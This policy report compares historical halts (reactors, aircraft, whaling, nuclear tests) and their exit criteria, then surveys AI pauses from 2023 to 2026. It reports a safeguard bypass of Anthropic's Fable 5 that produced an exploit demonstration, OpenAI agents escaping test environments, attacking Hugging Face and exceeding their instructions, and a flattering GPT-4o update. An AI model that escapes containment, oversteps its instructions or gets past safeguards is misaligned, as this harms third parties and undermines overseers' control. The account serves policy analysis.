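| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | About a year | 7 months | Containment matched to each type of experiment | Scientists at Asilomar |
| DC-10, 1979 | 12 days | 37 days | New inspection and maintenance rules | FAA |
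| Reactors similar to Three Mile Island, 1979 | 40 days | Up to 2 months | Specified changes to each plant | NRC |
| US airspace, 2001 | 77 minutes | 2 days for the first airliners | New security rules, airport by airport | FAA |
| Vioxx, 2004 | 4 years | Permanent | None | Nobody |
| European airspace, 2010 | 1 day | About 6 days | A limit on ash in the air | Regulators, once engine makers agreed |
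| Gulf deepwater drilling, 2010 | 38 days | 4½ months | New safety rules | Interior Department |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | 4 days | Permanent | A three-month deadline, then a law against restarting | Parliament |
| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Up to 14 months | First lasting restart in 2015; most never reopened | New safety standards and local consent | Nuclear regulator and governors |
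| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A few months | 3 years | A new review of proposals | Health department |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 4½ months | 20 months in the US | New software, rewiring and training | FAA, then other regulators |
| US stock market, March 2020 | About a second | 15 minutes | A timer | Nobody |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | 6 months after one trial case | 10 days | A review of the cases | CDC's advisers and the FDA |
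| Waymo on California freeways, 2026 | About 7 months | Still in force in late November | Proof of a correction | California DMV |

Halts that started quickly did not always end quickly. Germany closed its oldest reactors within four days and never reopened them, while biologists took about a year to pause recombinant DNA research and resumed most of it seven months later.

### Who has to prove what

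Exit criteria differ most in what happens when the evidence stays unclear. When a halt runs on a timer, the activity resumes unless someone extends the halt, so the burden of proof falls on people who still think the activity is dangerous. This suits a 15-minute trading halt but works badly when the reason for the halt remains, as it did with the bird flu research pause, which was planned for 60 days and lasted a year.

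If a halt ends only when a fix is proven, the halted company has to supply the proof, and the activity stays halted while there is doubt. This gives the company a strong reason to work fast. But the halt can be extended if engineers look harder and find more faults, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX's wiring. Requiring proof also works only for a fault that someone can test for, unlike the doubts about the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor.

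Staged reopening by license also requires the halted companies to show that they are fit to restart, but it lets the sound ones restart without waiting for the rest. Companies that cannot qualify stay closed, as happened to the American banks that failed to get a license in 1933.

A safety threshold agreed during a halt, like Europe's volcanic ash limit in 2010, is quick to apply. But the people who choose it are under pressure to be lenient because companies are losing money during the halt.

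A halt that ends when permanent rules replace it lasts until officials finish writing those rules. A laboratory or drilling company cannot shorten the wait by improving its own safety, and officials lose much less from delay than the people they have stopped. The 2025 US suspension of gain-of-function funding was still affecting research 18 months later. A halt with no planned way to end is even harder to lift, because anyone who wants to resume must first persuade a legislature, a regulator or the public to reconsider it.

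### The whaling moratorium

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), an intergovernmental body, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members could not agree on how many whales hunters could safely take, and some objected to whaling itself. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the IWC promised a "comprehensive assessment" of the effects by 1990 at the latest, after which members would consider new limits, but it did not promise that whaling would resume.

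The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for setting catch limits, and the commission accepted it. But members had also agreed that whaling could not restart without an inspection system. They spent years arguing about how many observers each ship should carry, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004, the chair proposed a staged reopening that would have confined whaling to national waters at first, perhaps for five years. By 2006, the talks had reached an impasse.

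The whaling moratorium lasted partly because of the voting rules. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, and neither side had that many, so the ban stayed in place by default. In 2005, Japan proposed inspection rules that would also have lifted the moratorium, and lost by 23 votes to 29. If the moratorium had instead been due to expire unless three-quarters of members renewed it, the same vote would have ended it, because its supporters had only 56 percent.

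The whaling ban has had gaps from the start. Norway objected to it and Iceland has a reservation, so both can continue commercial whaling, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. Japan hunted under scientific permits until it withdrew from the whaling convention in 2019. In *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by these three countries since 1986, but it also credits the moratorium with saving several species from extinction. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the latest attempt to reopen the way to commercial whaling failed in October 2026, when Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day of the meeting. The lack of a set way to end the moratorium helps countries that oppose whaling on principle.

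### California's wait for a waste repository

California's halt on new reactors has a clear condition for ending, but nobody in the state can meet it. Under a 1976 law, now in the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), the state cannot approve a new reactor until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. The law exempted reactors at two existing sites.

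Legislators wanted an early answer, so they told the commission to report by January 1978 on whether it could make the finding, according to the ruling in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. They kept the power to reject a favorable finding. The utility PG&E took its challenge to the law to the US Supreme Court and lost. The Court accepted the halt as a way for the state to avoid economic uncertainty, not as regulation of nuclear safety, which is a federal matter, according to the law journal article *Preemption*.

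The waste disposal technology that California's law requires before new nuclear plants can be built was still not in use half a century later, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). The Independent Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the law, calls it a de facto ban. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), which celebrates the law, counts half a dozen failed attempts to get around it in twenty years, the latest of which died in a state Assembly committee in April 2026. However safe its reactors are, a utility cannot end the halt itself, as Boeing could end the MAX grounding by fixing its airplane, because a utility cannot build a national waste repository.

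### Expiry dates that rarely end anything

Legislators often add a sunset clause to an emergency law so that it expires on a set date unless they renew it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) concluded that these clauses have often failed to make emergency laws temporary. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the act several times after little evaluation. John Finn's international study found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire.

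Renewal debates can be perfunctory. In 2006, only 13 British members of parliament attended the first debate on renewing a law that let the government restrict terrorism suspects' movements. A committee spent 32 minutes discussing a five-year extension of a later version. Some renewals are justified. Finn argues that a sunset clause succeeds if it produces better information and real debate, even when the law is renewed. Molloy and colleagues recommend requiring an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes.

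Emergency powers can also long outlast the emergency. Roosevelt closed the banks for about a week in 1933, but the United States remained formally in a state of national emergency from that March until the 1970s, according to Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy still relied on Roosevelt's declaration to control gold.

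Congress tried to fix this in 1976 by making the president renew each emergency every year. By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the main economic sanctions law, and 39 were still in force. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that the emergency declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979 was renewed again in November 2025. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but the president had declared a new one a year earlier to protect the same property.

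These powers are an imperfect guide to halts on companies. The president both uses them and decides whether to renew them, and many of the people these powers restrict are foreigners with little influence in Washington. Airlines and drilling companies can push much harder for a halt to end.

### What made halts fast

People who design halts often recommend the same few features. Each has a case in its favor and one against it.

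| Feature | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Authority settled beforehand | US exchanges stopped trading almost instantly in March 2020 | The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash and did not use it |
| Visible trigger | A door plug blew out in 2024, and the FAA grounded similar planes the next day | The whole country knew about Three Mile Island, but the NRC took 40 days to start closing similar reactors |
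| Narrow scope | The 2025 Airbus order covered only planes with suspect computers, and most were soon flying | The 2001 order covered every civilian flight, and pilots obeyed it |
| Rehearsal | Exchanges had tested their halt messages before 2020 | The New York Stock Exchange closed in 1914 after a meeting of under an hour, with no rehearsal |
| Equal treatment of competitors | The scientists who called for the 1974 pause gave up their own experiments | The 2010 drilling halt treated companies alike, and those with no part in the spill sued |
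| Published reasons | A judge blocked the first drilling order for lack of reasons; the fuller second order lasted until October | Officials explained the 2021 vaccine pause, and confidence in the vaccine was still low afterward |
| Credible way back | Depositors returned their cash once the Treasury had licensed banks | California's reactor halt has no practical way back and has survived every attempt to undo it |

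Settled authority saves time only when the person who holds it is willing to act. The slowest halts suggest that it also matters who controls the evidence. Merck and the maker of the Therac-25 both disputed early signs of danger, and Boeing knew more about the MAX's software than its regulators did. By contrast, people could observe share prices, hijacked airliners and an ash cloud without relying on the halted companies for information. Three Mile Island is again an exception, since the NRC had plenty of its own information.

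Chatham House, which examined three crises, similarly argues that governments acted quickly in 2008 partly because they understood how financial panic spreads and because every major economy was suffering at once. During the COVID-19 pandemic, disputes about the virus's origins and distrust of experts made cooperation harder.

### Why people accept a halt that hurts them

Psychologists have long argued that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if the procedure is fair. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 28 experiments. In a typical experiment, participants read about a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and said whether they supported it. The researchers then varied the decision and whether experts, politicians or voters made it.

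Participants cared about fair procedures, but whether they accepted the decision depended much more on getting the result they wanted. People who lose may also judge the same procedure less fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) had argued in *An integrative framework* that the effect of fair treatment depends on how good the result is, but Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign of this in their data.

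The history of halts is mostly consistent with the experiments, although reading about a school policy is very different from losing millions of dollars a day. Airlines grew angry during the 2010 ash closure even though regulators were consulting them. Halts met less resistance when airlines had other planes to fly or depositors could get their money afterward. Reducing people's losses through substitutes, financial backing or a short halt has probably won more acceptance than explaining the decision well. Giving reasons is still essential if the halted companies can sue.

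### Famous halts and forgotten ones

Comparisons like these cannot establish what makes a halt fast or accepted. The seven features above could combine in 128 ways if each were either present or absent, and the first table has only 16 halts. The features also tend to occur together. Stock exchanges, for example, have settled authority, a visible trigger and regular rehearsals, so their speed does not show which of these matters most.

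The sample is also biased toward famous halts, which are well documented because they were large, disputed or followed a disaster. An inspector who quietly stopped a dangerous product in time would have left far fewer records.

Missed halts are even harder to count, because most leave no record unless something goes wrong. If the chance of a second MAX crash before the software fix really had been about 2 percent, about 98 of 100 similar cases would have passed without a second crash, and Congress would probably never have investigated them. Studying only the two cases that ended in a crash would make every decision to keep flying look reckless.

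Few industries keep a record of the warnings they decided to ignore. Stock markets are a partial exception, since exchanges record prices on ordinary days as well as very bad ones. Those records helped regulators judge that the first trading halt of 1997 had been unnecessary.

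## Halts and pauses of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, companies and governments have stopped individual AI services, models and training runs, usually without a prepared procedure. Nobody has yet halted frontier AI development as a whole.

### Three early cases

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory stopped.

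The biologists who proposed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research were halting their own experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it and founded a rival AI company, xAI, the same year. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, and nobody had clear authority to stop them all.

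Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a different argument against a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for research, but governments could have used the six months to decide who may halt a model and on what evidence. Most had still not done so in 2026.

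At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT and because OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April, the authority said the service could return if OpenAI explained how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and asked users to confirm their age. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28 and had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check.

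People began evading Italy's block on ChatGPT almost at once. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose over the same period.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its quantitative tests looked good. Restoring the previous version took about a day. OpenAI had full authority over the model and still had a working older version, much like the airlines that fixed their Airbus A320s in 2025.

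### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, which was for the general public, used classifiers (smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests) and passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

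The government stopped both versions three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It presumably covered foreigners in the United States because US export rules can treat giving them technology as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so the company cut off all users. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

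The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

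Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was dangerous. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could also reproduce the demonstration. If those tests were sound, stopping Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit what attackers could do. Anthropic also says that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

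Anthropic was judging its own product, though, and officials had reason to worry that a trick that exposed minor flaws might also expose serious ones. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of behavior, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviors. It said nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, but officials could not have confirmed that from one report. A pause of a few days for testing would have been easy to defend. A longer pause is harder to defend, although Anthropic spent part of the time building a fix.

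Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore it to a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic knew who those users were, which was not true of the public. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

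| Feature | The order of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of one way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the order did not describe |
| Halting authority | The Commerce Department, using export controls |
| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice; Anthropic's other models stayed available |
| Detection of violations | Easy for public access; much harder for use inside Anthropic |
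| Exit criterion | None made public; in practice, a classifier that blocked the reported technique |
| Who bore the cost | Anthropic and its customers, including security teams that lost Mythos 5 |

The halt was fast because Anthropic controlled access to both models and obeyed an order it thought was wrong. The government's legal power also mattered. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove.

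The order's scope was its weakest feature. The government worried about misuse of the model's hacking skills, but it defined the halt by users' nationality, and an American criminal could have used the same technique. Fable 5 already had a filter that diverted many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The episode ended with a tightening of that filter, which would have left users with most of the model's capabilities. Officials could perhaps have asked for a very broad filter on the first day and let Anthropic narrow it later.

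The lack of a standard of evidence also made the order hard to accept. Anthropic believes that every current model has some bypass, and argued that applying the government's standard to all developers would essentially stop them from releasing new models. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools. Such a scale could give officials the threshold for a halt that they lacked in June, but it might be used to halt the same companies that are writing it.

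### A delayed release and two training pauses

OpenAI also delayed a model that June, holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It complied under protest and released the model in early July. According to Perez, the request rested on voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, but the order expressly did not authorize compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI had just seen the government cut off all users' access to a rival's models, so a voluntary request probably put more pressure on the company than usual.

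OpenAI later halted its own training twice. The first followed the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from a test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the halt on August 18. The second came on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

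Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had broken out of a secure test environment again the weekend before, so the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the first escape were inadequate. Waymo's robotaxis likewise entered closed freeway lanes after a software update meant to fix the problem. In both cases, the company itself had decided that the fix was adequate and resumed the activity.

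OpenAI said it would resume training after the second pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It set no date or test for resuming, and it would judge its own confidence. It also expected to pause again as AI developed. The two pauses show that a developer can stop an expensive training run at short notice, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether it restarted too soon.

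President Trump responded that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." On September 29, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

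### Calls for a prepared brake

By the time of the accord, several AI leaders had asked for stronger restraints than the president wanted. Amodei's June proposal for an agency like the FAA would require outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only for those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The order against Fable 5 concerned one of the four dangers, but the government issued it without a process like the one Amodei proposed.

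In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They asked for the ability to slow development, a smaller request than the immediate pause proposed in 2023.

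Amodei's September essay turned this into a plan. He wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training". First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks already give government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where such agreements might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

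His rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed by early afternoon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by evening. They had not agreed on what "slow" would mean in practice.

Some critics saw self-interest in the companies' support for restraint. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture," an attempt to shape rules in their own favor. Berkowitz thought endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The companies plainly had a self-interested motive, but that does not show the danger was invented, since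 OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company.

Both companies have since done some of what Sacks asked. OpenAI paused training two weeks later, though only after an incident. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision.

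Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait resembles a standby halt that ends on a timer. Nobody has to identify a danger for it to start, but the research can begin after two weeks even if the evaluators are still unsure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

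Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes powerful AI can be made safe. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If talks failed, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

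Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate." But he agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that following the law should not protect a developer from being sued. The main disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control much stronger models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and if he is right, pacing may be enough. Lifland's plan makes more sense if the work will take much longer, but nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take.

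Early in December, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. Their models had found weaknesses, which the companies say pose no immediate threat to the public. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Such a request is not binding, so the companies could choose which parts to accept.

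### Why most harmful systems kept running

Perez's study of recorded AI harm shows how unusual these halts are. Something stopped the system while it was doing harm in only 241 of 1,213 incidents, or about 20 percent. The incidents date from 2003 to 2026 and come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classified them separately, and the count leaves out cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

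| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Perez also asked what would have made a stop possible in the other 972 cases. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In 506, the technology for stopping it existed but no one had the legal or institutional authority to require it. The technology was missing in only 126.

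Among cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal in 87 percent of those involving systems that did not act on their own, but in only 14 percent of those involving AI agents. A new law alone would therefore not make agents stoppable. Perez had not planned this comparison, and few of the incidents involved agents, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

The classifications are uncertain too. The two models' labels matched in 80 percent of cases for what had stopped a system, but in only 60 percent for whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the differences using rules he had set beforehand. He also checked 24 cases in which the labels matched and reclassified five.

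The share of dangerous AI systems that nobody ever halts is probably lower than 80 percent, for two reasons. First, Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and went back to patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as having no stop. Second, the database records harms and near misses that became public, so it will leave out many systems that someone quietly stopped in time.

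### What the law allowed in December 2026

Existing US law can stop some uses of AI. In 2024, a court order obtained by the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete any models built from the images it had collected. Federal law has a gap on halting frontier models, and state AI laws do not fill it because they mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

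Rules written specifically for AI are often vague. Only seven of the forty instruments Perez surveyed contain binding duties to stop, and none fully specifies what to preserve during a halt. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure," but does not specify who should press it or when. The June order against Anthropic, though flawed, led to a staged return based on evidence, which the rules in Perez's survey barely address.

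| Measure | Who could order a halt | What it could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use | Proposed, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, by refusing approval | Release of advanced models | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
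| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Operation of a model | Introduced in July |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | Enforceable since August |

Congress has passed none of the American bills. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be introduced again. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a more drastic measure that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

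Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a concrete risk from a model. The office can then evaluate the model and hold talks with its provider before the Commission makes a request. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not set out how a withdrawn model could return to the market.

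## Where AI differs: rivals, copying and knowledge that cannot be recalled

Most earlier halts stopped something that one regulator could control. People who doubt that AI could be halted the same way point to rivals who would keep going, models that anyone can copy, and knowledge that nobody can take back.

The objection about rivals is probably the most serious. An airline with grounded planes loses sales, but it can fly again when the order ends. A country that stopped developing AI might lose its lead in hacking or weapons design to a hostile country and never regain it. The closest precedent is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958.

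### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put political pressure on the United States to do the same.

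That summer, an international conference of scientists studied how to detect secret tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting with negotiations on October 31, if the other two countries did too.

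This gave all three countries ten weeks' notice, and they hurried to test more weapons. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation HARDTACK II* records 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments in Nevada between September 12 and October 30. The Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic during the same weeks, ending its own halt after only about six months.

The Soviet Union then carried out two more tests in early November, after the talks had begun. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said the tests freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union did not test again for almost three years. If Eisenhower had resumed testing in response, the moratorium might have collapsed in its first two weeks.

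No treaty or inspection system supported the moratorium. In 1959, the United States and Britain extended it to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did. TIME pointed out that the United States would then suffer a propaganda loss if it tested first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted to avoid any fixed commitment and think of the halt as continuing from week to week. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), the president declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The United States did not test for the next 20 months, although it had made no promise to wait.

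The halt probably lasted because atmospheric tests were hard to hide and neither government wanted the blame for resuming them. Weapons laboratories also continued their other research, so stopping tests disrupted their work less. But the moratorium did not cover every rival. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Military officials in both superpowers pressed for new tests, and relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May.

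On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a speech by President Kennedy, says the Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months after preparing secretly for many months. The United States resumed underground testing in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring.

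Kennedy said that the new tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that another series might. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium." He had also considered keeping American laboratories ready to test at short notice, but decided this was impossible because top scientists would not stay focused on experiments that might never happen.

The nuclear testing moratorium shows that rivals can stop a dangerous activity for years without inspections. It worked while violations were easy to detect and a violator could not quickly gain a decisive advantage. An AI halt might lack both conditions. A training run produces no fallout for rivals to detect, and some researchers expect AI that improves its successors to quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

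### How quickly a pause would use up a lead

How long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and grew by a day each day after that.

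The gap in hacking ability is larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

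These figures compare published models, so they are only a rough guide to the American lead over China. American companies have stronger unreleased models. Some Chinese companies also seem to be keeping their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China.

Lifland's group, AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But its *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies depend partly on American progress. They use American research methods and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

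Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops completely. If China keeps advancing at its usual speed, it catches up in six months. If half of its progress comes from copying American companies, and that half disappears, it needs a year.

| Length of the US pause | Position if China keeps its usual speed | Position if China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US leads by 3 months | US leads by 4½ months |
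| 6 months | Level | US leads by 3 months |
| 9 months | China leads by 3 months | US leads by 1½ months |
| 12 months | China leads by 6 months | Level |

If the United States paused, China's progress would probably slow unevenly. Chinese companies could keep learning from American models that were already public, so they might advance quickly at first and slow down as they ran out of things to copy. Nobody has directly measured how much of their progress comes from copying. Depending on the answer, the United States might be able to pause for twice as long.

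A narrower pause uses up much less of the lead. Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic therefore gave up very little of its lead. The delay also adds very little time before dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic can still use the six weeks to improve its security.

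Waiting before using new models for AI research might do more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a rule requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, and they assume that companies would apply the wait to every improvement from January 2027.

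A single American company has less room to pause than the United States as a whole, because it also competes with other American companies. If Anthropic paused alone, it could lose its place to OpenAI or Google long before the United States lost its lead to China.

### Who should stop first

AI Futures Project thinks the United States should slow down even if China has not agreed to. It argues that China might follow, and that the United States could speed up again if China came too close. It also points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies. If China can steal new models soon after they are built, racing ahead speeds up China too. Slowing down while improving security might even give the United States a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrive.

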